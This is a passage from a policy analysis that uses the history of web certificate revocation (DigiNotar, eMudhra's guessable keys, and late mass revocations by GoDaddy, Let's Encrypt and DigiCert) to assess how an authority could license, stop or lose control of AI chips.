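| 15 million | 10,000 | 3.5 million | 1.8 gigabits per second |

Even the last row needs less than a twentieth of the bandwidth that GlobalSign's revocation list used after Heartbleed. The signing is manageable too. The authority would keep its keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant machines that sign data without revealing the key. The fastest commercial models can make around 20,000 signatures of this kind a second, so the authority would need two for the first row and about 175 for the last, plus spares. These would cost little compared with 15 million chips that may cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

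If the load became a problem, the authority could sign in batches. It would use a hash tree to combine the 1,000 nonces from one chip into a single short value, then sign that value once. Each block would receive the signature and about ten intermediate values, enough to confirm that its nonce was included. This would cut the number of signatures a thousandfold, but every block would need extra circuits to do the check. The web is adopting the same technique for its next generation of certificates, which Ristić expects to be in use by the end of 2027.

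So volume is probably not the hard part. The signing service would have to be large and very reliable, but companies already run services of this size.

### Old and isolated chips

Chips that already exist are a harder problem because they run without a licence, so withholding one wouldn't disable them. Firmware updates might bring some of them into the scheme, but only if the chips were built with the necessary security blocks and their owners agreed to install the updates.

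Older chips without blocks would matter less as total computing power grew. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If this continued for 40 months after the first chips with blocks went on sale, and every new chip had them, the older ones would provide only a sixteenth of the total, even if none had worn out. That share may not matter much if the authority wants to keep any one company from getting far ahead of the others. But the authority still couldn't disable the older chips, which is a problem if it fears what someone could do with the amount of computing available before the scheme began.

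Some data centres have no internet connection, often because they handle military or commercial secrets. Staff could carry in a list of banned chips on a disk without taking anything out. Petrie's main design also requires about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip to come out each time, and he acknowledges that operators may worry about leaks. Nonces and encrypted data both look like random digits, so if an attacker had corrupted the software that collects the nonces, a guard checking the disk couldn't tell whether it also held other data.

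The small volume of data limits what could leak. With 100,000 chips and two exchanges a day, about two gigabytes would leave the building daily. An attacker who replaced all of that with stolen data would need 500 days to copy out a one-terabyte AI model, and the chips would stop long before then because they wouldn't get valid licences. But a password or an encryption key would fit in one or two nonces. Petrie's variant with predictable nonces would reduce this risk, since the authority could work out the nonces and send in the licences without receiving anything from the site.

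*Atlas* (2026) describes another way to deal with hard-to-reach devices, which doesn't require them to receive or obey anything. It is designed for connected devices such as sensors, for which ordinary revocation lists are too big and OCSP needs too much network access. The system sends compressed lists to the gateways that the devices connect through, and a gateway cuts off any device whose certificate is listed. For AI chips, the equivalent would be for cloud customers, network operators and other data centres to refuse to connect to banned hardware. This could isolate a chip whose owner needs to sell its services, but it wouldn't affect one that was already isolated and working only for its owner. For such chips, the authority would have to rely on a licence running out.

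## What happens when the authority's own keys are compromised?

Stop orders, ban lists and operating licences only work if nobody except the authority can sign them. When certificate authorities have lost that control, browser makers have updated their software to reject those authorities' certificates, sometimes within hours. A software update can't change a public key built into a chip's circuits, so if the matching private key is compromised, the chip might have to be replaced.

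### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that issued certificates to ordinary websites and to the Dutch government. The security firm Fox-IT investigated a break-in there and found that the intruder had entered on 17 June 2011 through public web servers running outdated software, then reached the machines that issued certificates. Those machines were in a physically secure room but connected to DigiNotar's internal network. They also shared one Windows domain, so a single administrator's login gave access to all of them, and its password was weak enough to guess by brute force.

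DigiNotar kept its private keys in hardware security modules, but the intruder didn't need to copy the keys, because the issuing machines could use the modules to sign certificates. False certificates began to appear on 10 July. Fox-IT counted 531, for names that included Google, Skype, Mozilla and the CIA.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it didn't warn the public or the browser makers. It missed at least one, which was valid for all of Google's sites, and in August somebody used it to intercept connections to Google in Iran. Browsers had sent DigiNotar OCSP queries about the certificate, which let Fox-IT measure the interception. The queries came from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, and Fox-IT concluded that the aim was to read private communications there. The interceptor didn't need to block the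 queries, because DigiNotar's server answered "good" for any serial number it hadn't revoked, even one it had no record of issuing.

The interception became known in late August, when a user in Iran asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a warning for Gmail. Chrome had a built-in list of the CAs that could vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. By then, attackers had first broken into DigiNotar ten weeks earlier, and the company had known about the intrusion for almost six weeks.

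Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's own root within days. But DigiNotar also issued certificates under the Dutch state's root, and government departments relied on them for public websites and for exchanging data between computers. The government at first believed that this part of the business was safe, and Mozilla exempted it from its block. On 3 September, after seeing Fox-IT's findings, the government withdrew its trust and took over running the company. Microsoft still agreed to delay its blocking update in the Netherlands for about a week so that Dutch organisations could replace their certificates. Dutch users stayed exposed longer than others because their country depended on DigiNotar the most. The company went bankrupt that month.

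### eMudhra

In October 2026, a researcher known as Wayne found that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to the Indian certificate authority eMudhra. This required only the certificates themselves, not a break-in at eMudhra.

The private key for such a certificate is a whole number. To get the public key, the CA takes a fixed point on an elliptic curve and adds it to itself that many times, using the curve's own arithmetic. Reversing the calculation is impractical if the number has more than 100 digits, as it should. eMudhra's eight numbers were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237, so an attacker could find each one by adding the point to itself at most 255 times until the result matched the public key in the certificate. Geller (2026), in *Weak encryption certificates could have let hackers easily spoof websites*, puts the keys' randomness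 at three to eight bits, where hundreds are normal. An AI agent recovered all eight from a single prompt, according to Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*. The certificates still looked normal, because a public key made from the number 4 is a valid point on the curve and passes every structural check, as Helme notes.

Six of the intermediates could sign certificates for websites and two could sign them for software makers. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, traces the intermediates to a batch of 24 that eMudhra generated on 30 April 2025 in a key ceremony, the formal procedure a CA uses to create its keys. eMudhra blamed a faulty script, which had produced a second, weaker set of keys with labels similar to those of the proper ones. The company then published certificates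 for the wrong set.

A warning sign had appeared within weeks. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2025) records an earlier fault, in which the revocation lists for the six website intermediates failed their signature checks in May and June 2025. The CA Sectigo, which had also signed the intermediates, wrote to eMudhra about the failures, but eMudhra's e-mail filter quarantined the first message. After a second message, eMudhra reported that it had used the wrong key and published new lists. The signatures on those lists had to match the public keys in the certificates, so eMudhra probably fixed the error by switching to the weak keys. It also added an automatic check that each signature matched its certificate, but this check cannot detect weak keys.

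Once Wayne had reported the problem, the large software makers acted quickly.

| Date in October 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 17 | Wayne reports the keys; Chrome and Firefox block the intermediates |
| 18 | eMudhra revokes them |
| 19 | Apple blocks them |
| 20 | Microsoft blocks them; Mozilla makes the incident public and removes the root that signed them from its list of trusted roots |
| 22 | eMudhra announces that it will stop issuing website certificates |
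| 23 | Apple also blocks the root |

According to Jackson, in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the intermediates in Firefox at 22:59, less than three hours later. It did this by pushing a list to browsers that took effect without a restart.

The blocks didn't protect most other software. Helme explains that tools such as curl, which downloads files, and programming languages such as Python, Java and Go usually rely on a list of roots stored on the computer and don't check for revocation by default. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, lists separate updates for Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, Go, Node.js, Python's certificate package and many others, some of which were still pending. Even on a Mac, some command-line tools read their own file of roots, so Apple's block didn't affect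 them. Tsai (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, quotes Filippo Valsorda, who maintains Go's cryptography, predicting a clean-up "bigger than Heartbleed" because of the forgotten servers and unmaintained devices. When Cloudflare published *4 real?* (2026) on 30 October, it had patched its own systems, but part of the internet was still exposed.

Public certificate logs partly settled whether anyone had used the keys. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari reject a website certificate unless it comes with proof that a log has recorded it. The logs held no website certificates from the eight intermediates, so nobody could have used a forged one against those browsers. But an attacker could have shown an unlogged certificate to software that doesn't require that proof. The logs also couldn't rule out misuse of the two keys for signing software, since CAs don't have to log those certificates.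 India's computer emergency response team had seen no malicious use by 21 October, which is mildly reassuring. But the keys had been open to anyone for more than 17 months, and the team might have missed a carefully targeted attack.

eMudhra (2026) described its exit as voluntary. Website certificates brought in only about 1% of its revenue, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026), and its chairman said the attention was out of proportion to that. Its shares had fallen by 40% in two days. The company maintained that the eight intermediates had never issued a customer's certificate, but it estimated that about 30,000 certificates elsewhere under the same root would need replacing.

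Removing the root also did some damage. When Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the main record of the incident, was last updated on 10 November, Mozilla had linked it to two complaints that Indian government sites wouldn't load, including the site where small businesses register. The record was still open, with two requests for information outstanding. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that eight CA certificates beyond the original eight had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn its trust.

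### Why a root can't revoke itself

The CAs above eMudhra's intermediates could revoke them, but a root has no CA above it. Within the system, only the root's own key could sign its revocation, and the thief may also have that key.

A compromised root could still sign a message telling everyone to stop trusting it. People could safely believe the message whoever signed it, because if a thief could sign it, the key is compromised anyway. But the root can't use its old key to introduce a new one, since the thief could introduce a false replacement the same way. The thief could also keep publishing new revocation lists that omit the root. Browsers don't normally check roots for revocation anyway, so the browser maker has to remove the root from its list of trusted roots.

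To recover, the web therefore depends on a second authority, the software maker, which signs its updates with different keys. Jackson advised other organisations that maintain lists of trusted roots that they needed to do nothing if their software reliably checked for revocation and refused to connect without an answer. Otherwise, they had to block the intermediates themselves or, if their software couldn't do that, consider removing the whole root.

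Security then depends on the software makers' own keys. A thief with the key that signs a browser's updates could put false root certificates on millions of computers. But the web has several major software makers, and people can install a different browser if one of them fails.

### When a CA is too large to remove

Browser makers could remove eMudhra's root with little disruption. The 30,000 certificates that needed replacing were about one in every 30,000 valid on the web, by Schanck's count for 2024. Removing a large CA would be much harder. Szalachowski, Chuat and Perrig (2016), in *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)*, cite a finding that in March 2013 a single key belonging to the CA GoDaddy had signed 26% of all valid certificates. If someone had stolen that key, browser makers would have had to either let the thief impersonate any site or block about a quarter of the secure web.

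Szalachowski and colleagues call such CAs "too big to be revoked" and contrast DigiNotar with Comodo, a much larger CA that intruders also attacked in 2011. Browser makers removed DigiNotar but kept Comodo. But the two CAs also differed in how severe their breaches were and how they responded. Comodo's intruder had used a reseller's account to obtain nine certificates, and Comodo revoked them and told the browser makers within days. DigiNotar had lost control of its own signing machines and didn't disclose the breach. The GoDaddy figure is therefore stronger evidence of the problem than this comparison.

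Szalachowski and colleagues' solution, PKISN, cancels a CA's key only from the moment of the theft, so that older certificates stay valid:

1. Every certificate goes into a public log, which records when it arrived. A thief can write a false date inside a certificate, but can't change the log's record.
2. Each CA also has a revocation key, which it keeps offline and never uses for daily work.
3. After a theft, the CA looks in the log for the first certificate it didn't intend to issue and takes that as the time of the compromise.
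4. It uses the revocation key to sign a message that cancels its main key from that time onwards. A software maker or a CA higher in the chain can do the same.
5. Browsers accept certificates logged before that time and reject later ones. They also ignore any revocations the thief made after it.

Sites with older certificates would stay online, and their owners would have days or weeks to get new ones. Chrome already does something similar when it phases out a badly run CA, by continuing to accept certificates logged before a chosen date.

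PKISN works best if the thief's certificates appear in the log. With eMudhra, no log showed any misuse, but the danger began on the day the company created the certificates, so the safe cut-off would have been that day. The eight intermediates had no customers, so this would have disrupted no one. If they had been in use for 17 months, it would have cancelled everything they had signed.

Operating licences would avoid some of this trouble because they are short-lived and the authority regularly replaces them. But a single licensing authority would be even harder to remove than GoDaddy, because every chip might depend on it for its next licence, whereas a website can move to another CA.

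### Three ways to lose control of the chips

An attacker could steal a chip authority's keys, destroy them, or take over the service that uses them. These attacks have different consequences, and a measure that protects against one can make another more likely. Petrie considers theft and destruction, along with a severed network, but doesn't treat a takeover of the service as a separate case.

Anyone who stole the authority's private key could sign licences for any chip that accepts that key, and would need little equipment to do it. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with 10,000 security blocks each and two licences per block per day, would need about 23,000 signatures a second, which one ordinary server could produce. The theft might also stay secret, because a chip owner using the stolen key could keep sending the authority normal licence requests, then carry on computing after the authority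 refused one.

A thief who steals the key that signs licences can run chips the authority wants to stop, but can't stop anyone else's. If the authority uses stop commands instead, a thief with the signing key could order every reachable chip to halt.

**Destroyed keys.** If every copy of the private key were lost, the authority could never sign another licence, and the chips would stop for good when their allowances ran out. A million chips at $30,000 each would be $30 billion of hardware that nobody could switch on again. The web has no close equivalent, because if a CA lost its root key, its existing certificates would still work and sites could get their next ones from a competitor. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, which makes such a loss unlikely, but each backup is another copy that somebody might steal.

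An attacker who controls the licensing servers could stop every chip, or only those of one company or country, by refusing renewals, and perhaps demand a ransom. This doesn't require copying or destroying anything. Signatures don't protect against it, because the attacker can withhold a renewal without forging one.

Owners would notice refused renewals at once. If licences lasted seven days and owners renewed them daily, the authority would have about six days to regain control, or to restart the service elsewhere from backup keys, before chips began to stop. A patient attacker would therefore spend weeks corrupting the backups before refusing any renewals. This is plausible, since DigiNotar's intruder went unnoticed for a month.

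An attacker inside the service could also approve chips, as the DigiNotar intruder approved certificates, and this would be much harder to notice. Keeping the keys in hardware security modules would limit the damage, since the approvals would end when the attacker lost access. But Petrie's blocks add each new licence to their existing allowance, so the attacker could stockpile licences. If a licence lasts half a day, a chip with 1,000 blocks needs 3.65 million licences to run for five years. A service built to supply a million such chips could sign enough for about 550 of them in a day. Those chips would then be outside the authority's control until somebody switched them off. Capping the allowance a block can hold would prevent this.

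DigiNotar ran outdated software and used a guessable password. A chip authority should have far better security, but it would also attract far more capable attackers, including governments whose chips it could disable.

### Why keys in silicon are hard to replace

Petrie's 2025 design wires the authority's public key into every security block to reduce the risk that someone loads the wrong key after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. As a result, neither an owner nor the authority can replace the key without altering thousands of tiny circuits.

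Mozilla dealt with eMudhra by changing a list on its users' computers. If somebody stole the key for a batch of AI chips, the blocks that check licences on those chips would keep accepting the thief's licences for as long as the chips worked. If the authority lost the key, it couldn't give the blocks a new one.

Storing the public key in firmware, as in Petrie's 2024 design, would let the chip maker repair some losses by sending out an update with a new key, acting as the second authority as a browser maker does on the web. If the old key had been destroyed, owners would be eager to install the update because their chips would otherwise stop. If it had been stolen, honest owners might still install the update, but anyone using the stolen key would refuse. A browser update, by contrast, protects the person who installs it. Storing the key in firmware also gives an attacker another target,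 since anyone who could sign firmware could replace the authority's key with their own.

The web's other protection is to keep root keys offline, so that a CA can recover from the theft of an intermediate key. Petrie's blocks check each licence directly against the key in the circuit, so the authority has to use its irreplaceable key thousands of times a second. A designer could add an intermediate key, but the blocks have no clock and couldn't tell when it had expired. Petrie's variant in which each block permanently counts its licences might solve this. The offline key could authorise an intermediate key for only the next 100 licences, so a stolen intermediate key would stop working on each chip once the chip had used those 100 licences.

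Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 batches of equal size, one stolen key would unlock only 5% of the chips. But this helps only if the authority keeps the keys apart, and at DigiNotar a single login gave access to all the issuing machines. Requiring several organisations to sign together would make theft harder, but it would also make a key easier to lose.

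Petrie also suggests mixing in other kinds of block, which would help against a thief with only one key. In Petrie's version without public-key cryptography, each block has a secret 256-bit key and the authority keeps a copy. The keys for a million chips with 1,000 such blocks each would take up 32 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. The authority would have to protect that file from loss as well as theft, because the chips would stop if it lost the file, just as they would if it lost the private key.

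An error like eMudhra's would be especially dangerous in hardware. Suppose the manufacturer wired in a public key from a similarly labelled set of weak keys. The chips would accept genuine licences and pass their tests, but anyone who read the public key could work out the private one. Trying every private key below 256 would catch this mistake in less than a second, though it would miss subtler weaknesses. Nobody ran even that check on eMudhra's certificates for 17 months. If someone discovered the fault after the chips went on sale, the authority could regain control only by taking them back from their owners or waiting for newer chips to outnumber them.

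## Do authorities revoke when they are supposed to?

An authority with safe keys and a working network still has to decide to revoke. Revoking is technically easy for a CA, but CAs have repeatedly missed their industry's deadlines for revoking faulty certificates, usually because customers couldn't install replacements in time and the CA didn't want to break their websites.

### The deadlines and who enforces them

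Certificate authorities (CAs) once had to revoke a certificate within 24 hours for any of 15 reasons. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) relaxed this rule, on the grounds that the deadline could cause "undue harm" to customers when nobody was about to misuse the certificate. The current rule, *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, keeps the 24-hour limit for the most serious faults, including evidence of a compromised private key, certificates that the customer never authorised, and the discovery that the CA's check of who controlled a domain was unreliable.

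For other faults, the CA should revoke the certificate within 24 hours and must do so within five days. These faults include any departure from the industry's rules or the CA's own published policy, even a harmless one.

The CA/Browser Forum can't punish a CA that misses a revocation deadline, but browser makers can stop trusting its certificates through their root programmes. Browser makers don't grant extensions. Mozilla leaves each CA to decide whether revoking on time would do more harm than the faulty certificates. A CA that chooses to delay must publish its reasons and a timetable, and its next audit must list the breach. Google's Chrome team takes a similar approach, and said in a statement on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public tracker, that it doesn't base decisions about trust on a single incident unless the failure is egregious. A CA can therefore miss one deadline and suffer only some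 embarrassment, but if it misses deadlines repeatedly, it seriously risks losing browsers' trust.

### GoDaddy in October 2026

In October 2026, somebody outside GoDaddy noticed that some of its certificates didn't match its published policy. According to the company's incident report in Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy*, the mismatch was in the codes that identify the policy behind each certificate and the web addresses where people can read that policy. GoDaddy stopped issuing certificates, corrected the policy document to match the existing ones, and started again, so an identical certificate issued a day later would have complied.

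The existing certificates still broke the rules, so GoDaddy had five days to revoke them. It first counted 404,607 certificates, about 98% of which were the most basic kind. It began contacting customers on 14 October, eventually by e-mail, text message and phone. In a second report on Mozilla Bugzilla, it admitted that it would miss the deadline of 23:45 UTC on 18 October. It was still arranging replacements with customers, including governments, financial firms and health services.

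GoDaddy had revoked 170,566 certificates by the deadline, or 42% of the final total. Less than six hours later it had revoked 227,422. At that pace it could have revoked the whole batch in about 41 hours, so its equipment didn't cause the delay.

By 22 October, none of the faulty certificates remained valid. GoDaddy had revoked 378,067 of them and the other 25,576 had expired, for a final count of 403,643, according to *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab.

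GoDaddy revoked the certificates later than the rules allowed, but some customers still hadn't installed replacements. That day, Gibraltar's public broadcaster, GBC, warned that government websites might be inaccessible or show security warnings (*Government websites inaccessible following error by website security company*, 2026). The government was replacing the certificates and advised people not to bypass the warnings. Etail Solutions, a software company, also had to replace a certificate used by its web application. In a notice copied in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026), the company called the matter "purely a compliance issue".

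### Let's Encrypt in 2020

Let's Encrypt faced a larger batch of certificates in 2020. A website's owner can publish a record naming the CAs that may issue certificates for it. On 29 February, Let's Encrypt found that a bug had sometimes stopped its software from rechecking these records before issuing. The bug affected about three million certificates, or 2.6% of those then active.

In *Let's Encrypt*, the CA's report on Mozilla's tracker, jaas explained that misuse was unlikely. It would have required an owner to forbid Let's Encrypt after getting a certificate from it, and then somebody to request another one within a few weeks. Let's Encrypt asked for an exemption from the five-day rule, but Mozilla replied that it doesn't grant exemptions.

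By the deadline on 5 March, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56%. It was confident that the owners had already replaced almost all of these. It gave priority to 445 certificates for sites whose records now forbade it to issue them. It deliberately left the other 1,336,893 valid, most of them still in use.

Let's Encrypt argued that revoking these certificates would make the web less safe. Many visitors who saw an error page would search for a way around it, and the top Google result for Firefox's error message suggested turning off the OCSP check. They probably wouldn't turn it back on, and many needless warnings might also teach them to ignore real ones. Over the following weeks, Let's Encrypt revoked more certificates as their owners replaced them. By 29 May none were still valid, partly because they expired after 90 days.

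### DigiCert and the court order

DigiCert's problem in July 2024 was formally more serious. It was a fault in the check of who controlled a domain, so the 24-hour limit applied. One way to prove control was to publish a random value from DigiCert in the domain's records. The rules required an underscore before the value, but since about 2019 DigiCert had sometimes left it out. Without it, someone who could create ordinary subdomains on a site might have been able to get a certificate for the whole domain.

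DigiCert took about 20 hours to list the 83,267 affected website certificates and notify their owners, and only then started counting the 24 hours it had to revoke them. Some customers took the e-mail for a phishing attempt, and others didn't see it. In the company's report on the delay, Rowley (2024) blames the short deadline and customers who still replaced certificates by hand.

One customer, Alegeus Technologies, runs a payment platform for health benefits, and hundreds of its clients needed to help replace the certificates. Its contracts generally promised them much more than a day's notice. On 30 July, Alegeus asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant after hearing only one side. By DigiCert's account, the judge granted it about an hour later, before DigiCert could respond. The order barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates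 for seven days or until a hearing, whichever came first.

According to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), Alegeus told the court that people would lose access to their healthcare accounts, that Alegeus would face penalties and lawsuits, and that a week's delay would not harm DigiCert. It also pointed out that DigiCert had made the original error. No one told the judge why the web needs prompt revocation, and Alegeus hadn't supplied all the contract documents. DigiCert later maintained that its terms allowed it to revoke without notice. It helped Alegeus replace the certificates, and on 2 August the two companies jointly asked the court to lift the restraining order, which it did the next day.

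The order protected only Alegeus, but within an hour DigiCert had postponed the deadline for all its affected customers to 3 August. Operators of critical infrastructure had already been contacting it. At first it meant to allow the extra time only in exceptional circumstances, but so many customers claimed to qualify that its staff couldn't examine the claims. On 1 August it stopped trying and gave every customer who hadn't finished until the 3rd. Some still found the deadline tight. heise online's *DigiCert* reports that a large German telecommunications company ordered extra Saturday shifts to replace several thousand certificates.

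| | Let's Encrypt, 2020 | DigiCert, 2024 | GoDaddy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Skipped check of which CAs the owner allows | Missing underscore in the check of who controls the domain | Certificates didn't match the published policy |
| Time allowed | 5 days | 24 hours | 5 days |
| Certificates affected | 3,048,289 | 83,267 | 403,643 |
| Revoked on time | 56% | None, by DigiCert's account | 42% |
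| Last ones revoked or expired | 12 weeks late | 4 days late | Within 4 days of the deadline |

In these cases, three of the largest CAs had the technical means to revoke everything at once, but each chose to wait. The cases are on record because the CAs missed their deadlines, so they don't show how often CAs revoke on time.

### Entrust and the demand for plans

DigiCert had a recent example of what could happen to a CA that repeatedly delayed revocation. About a month earlier, Chrome had announced that it would remove the CA Entrust from its root programme. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a blog post about the Alegeus case, quotes Chrome's reasons, which included "a pattern of compliance failures" and unmet promises to improve. Many of the failures were late revocations.

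Browser makers can credibly threaten to remove a CA, but they can hardly do so for every missed deadline. Chrome's team accepted that DigiCert's customers had faced real difficulties and said that the delay alone wasn't cause for enforcement. Sectigo, a competitor, pressed DigiCert to promise, as the CAs Telia and Hongkong Post had, never to delay a revocation deliberately, but DigiCert refused.

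Browser makers have since asked CAs to prepare. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* presents late revocation as a main target of the root programme rules that took effect in March 2025. According to Wilson (2025), in *March 2025 Mozilla News*, these rules require CAs to oblige customers by contract to cooperate with the deadlines. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* gave CAs until 1 September 2025 to complete a plan for revoking large numbers of certificates. A CA/Browser Forum ballot that July proposed adding the same duty to the industry's common rules. CAs must test their plans every year and show them to auditors on request, but need not publish them.

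Let's Encrypt (2026) described one such drill. It pretended to have overlooked a rule change, stopped issuing certificates on its test system, and prepared to revoke the supposedly affected ones there and signal customers' software to renew. It didn't revoke any real certificates, as a more demanding test would. Mozilla raised the idea of revoking a small random sample of real certificates, but a CA objected in *MRSP 3.0*, a public discussion of the new rules. The CA said its contracts allowed revocation for security or compliance, and it didn't think it should use that right just for practice.

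GoDaddy's case suggests that a plan isn't enough. The company started its mass revocation plan immediately but still missed the deadline for more than half the certificates. A CA can run a drill on a test system to check that its own revocation process works, but the drill won't show whether a hospital or a ministry will install a new certificate within five days.

### Is it worth revoking harmless certificates?

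Supporters of strict deadlines don't trust CAs to judge which faults are harmless. The CA made the mistake and its customers pay it, so it has reasons to play down the danger. Mozilla's guidance therefore doesn't accept the lack of a security risk as an excuse for delaying revocation. Supporters also see harmless cases as practice for dangerous ones, since a site that can't replace its certificate within a day will be just as slow if someone steals its key. One participant in Ladd's *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system* (2024) wanted CAs to revoke certificates as soon as they had a list of the affected ones, even if critical systems went down for a while, because the owners of those systems would then prepare properly.

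There is some evidence that authorities are also slow to revoke when the problem is a real danger rather than paperwork. In an earlier incident, a leak connected with the security company Fortinet exposed private keys. GoDaddy was late in revoking certificates that used them, as hanno reported in *GoDaddy*, another entry on Mozilla's tracker.

Critics reply that revoking a harmless certificate disrupts a service and protects nobody. A reader of the blog post about Alegeus asked what risk the company's certificates posed, since its lawsuit showed that it had authorised them. The GoDaddy revocation supports the critics even more strongly, because the policy edit had already fixed the fault for every new certificate.

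Trivial errors can oblige other CAs to revoke certificates too. Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* records that Microsoft had five days to revoke because of a copy-and-paste mistake in a policy document, and missed the deadline. In July 2026, the CA HARICA had to revoke nearly four months' worth of certificates issued to customers of one service because they didn't match its policy. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) warned administrators that these included certificates they had just renewed because of an earlier incident.

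The rule may also discourage CAs from writing useful policies. Minutes of the CA/Browser Forum record the concern that the more explicit a policy is, the more ways a CA has to break it and be forced to revoke. One proposal would let CAs specify in advance that breaking certain details of a policy requires slower revocation or none.

The critics have the better argument about certificates like GoDaddy's. The deadline punishes the wrong people, since GoDaddy made the mistake but Gibraltar's government had to repair its websites. Marking harmless details in advance would avoid this without letting a CA excuse itself afterwards. Strictness is easier to justify when the fault is in checking who controls a domain, because the CA may not know which of 83,267 certificates went to an impostor. Chrome's Ryan Dickson suggested that CAs could check each applicant in several independent ways, so that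 a flaw in one check wouldn't have to lead to revocation.

### A chip authority might hesitate too

The chips an authority wants to stop might also run a hospital's scheduling system, a bank's fraud checks or a government's own software. The authority could have a valid reason, a working key and chips that would shut down on command, and still fail to stop them because it decided to wait rather than disrupt those services.

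Website owners had an easier task than these users would have. GoDaddy's customers only needed to install a new certificate, and many still took more than five days. A chip owner under a stop order can't simply get a new licence, because the order is meant to stop the chips. The hospital would have to move its work to another company with suitable chips to spare, which could take much longer.

However, most of the certificates in these cases were probably harmless, so an authority might act faster against a real danger. Browser makers quickly blocked eMudhra's weak keys, which had no customers, but Microsoft delayed its DigiNotar block in the Netherlands, where the government depended on the CA. Two cases can't prove it, but they suggest that the delay depends partly on how many people rely on the target, even when the danger is clear.

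Operating licences may not solve this problem, even though chips stop if the authority does nothing. The authority would have so many licences to issue that it would have to approve them automatically. Someone would then have to intervene to refuse a renewal, and hesitation would keep the chips running, just as it keeps a faulty certificate valid. Requiring an official to reapprove each owner every month would put the burden on those who want the chips to keep running, but a missed signature could then stop chips wrongly.

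An owner could also go to court, as Alegeus did, and a judge could order the authority to keep renewing licences until a hearing. With a seven-day licence renewed daily, the owner would have at least six days to seek such an order before any chip stopped. This would help an owner targeted by mistake, but it would also give a guilty owner time to find a reason for delay. If a stop command took effect in seconds, neither owner would have time to get an order. One participant in the DigiCert discussion warned that browser makers might respond to court orders by demanding revocation faster than any customer could get to a judge.

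### When a state gives the order

A CA relies on contracts and is paid by the customers whose certificates it revokes. A state could write its power to disable chips into law, specify when a court may suspend an order, and fine or prosecute an owner who resists. It wouldn't depend on the owner's fees, but it might depend on the owner's chips for its own work, or on the owner for jobs and tax revenue.

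Supervision would probably be weaker for AI hardware. Browser makers can remove a CA that keeps missing deadlines, and anyone could follow GoDaddy's progress on a public tracker. A government that quietly decided not to stop a data centre might not have to explain itself to anyone. If several countries had agreed to enforce the same limits, the others might not learn of the decision unless the agreement gave them access to the licensing records.

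A chip authority could prepare more easily because it would deal with a few data centres instead of thousands of website owners. DigiCert had no time to work out which customers really were exceptional. A chip authority could ask each data centre in advance which essential services it runs and where those services would move if it closed.

The authority might also keep licensing the chips that a hospital uses and stop licensing the rest. But unless the exempted chips were unable to do the forbidden work, the owner could move that work onto them. If the authority exempted 5,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000, the owner could use them to continue a banned training run at up to a twentieth of its former speed, and the hospital would still lose its service.

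## How has the power to revoke been misused, and who would trust it over chips?

A CA can also revoke a certificate when it shouldn't. People have tricked CAs into revoking certificates, forced them to do so by leaking keys, and compelled them through courts and sanctions. Some of these revocations were abuses, while others were lawful, though the targets resented them. Anyone who buys an AI chip with an off-switch has to consider who might use the switch and why. Both NVIDIA and the Chinese government have objected to putting off-switches in chips.

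### A forged key

In 2017, the journalist and security researcher Hanno Böck tested how carefully CAs checked reports of compromised keys before revoking certificates. *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key* (Böck, 2017) describes how he registered two domains anonymously and got test certificates from Symantec and Comodo, the largest CAs at the time. He then lied to each company, saying he had found the private key online.

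Böck had forged the private keys. In RSA, the system he used, a public key consists of two numbers, *N* and *e*, where *N* is the product of two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. A private key file contains *p* and *q* along with a copy of the public key. Böck copied *N* and *e* from his certificate and filled in the rest with unrelated numbers. A CA could have detected the forgery by checking whether *p* times *q* equals *N*, or by signing a message with the supposed private key and checking the signature.

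Symantec did neither. SecurityWeek reported that Symantec later admitted it had only compared the *N* in the file with the *N* in the certificate. Böck had hidden his fake among real leaked keys to make the report look credible. Comodo noticed a problem with its fake key, but Symantec revoked the certificate. When Böck wrote as the site's owner to ask why, Symantec insisted that his key had been compromised, although he had already told it under his real name that the key was faulty.

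This did no harm, because Böck owned the site. But he needed only public information to make the fake key, and he thinks Symantec would very likely have revoked other people's certificates on the same evidence.

False evidence about a chip could be harder to detect than false evidence about a certificate. A calculation can show whether a private key matches a certificate, but not whether somebody has smuggled a chip. The authority would have to judge shipping records and informants' reports, which a competitor could fake.

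Even an automatic location check could mislead an authority with the power to disable chips. In one method, a server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because anyone who can interfere with the connection can add a delay. If the authority treated slow replies as proof of smuggling, it could disable a chip that had never moved.

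### A reseller with 23,000 private keys

Trustico, a British certificate reseller, found another way to force revocations in February 2018. DigiCert had recently taken over Symantec's certificate business, and browser makers were about to stop trusting Symantec's older certificates because of its poor record. Trustico, which was moving its business to Comodo, asked DigiCert to revoke about 50,000 certificates Trustico had sold, but DigiCert wanted evidence that the keys were compromised.

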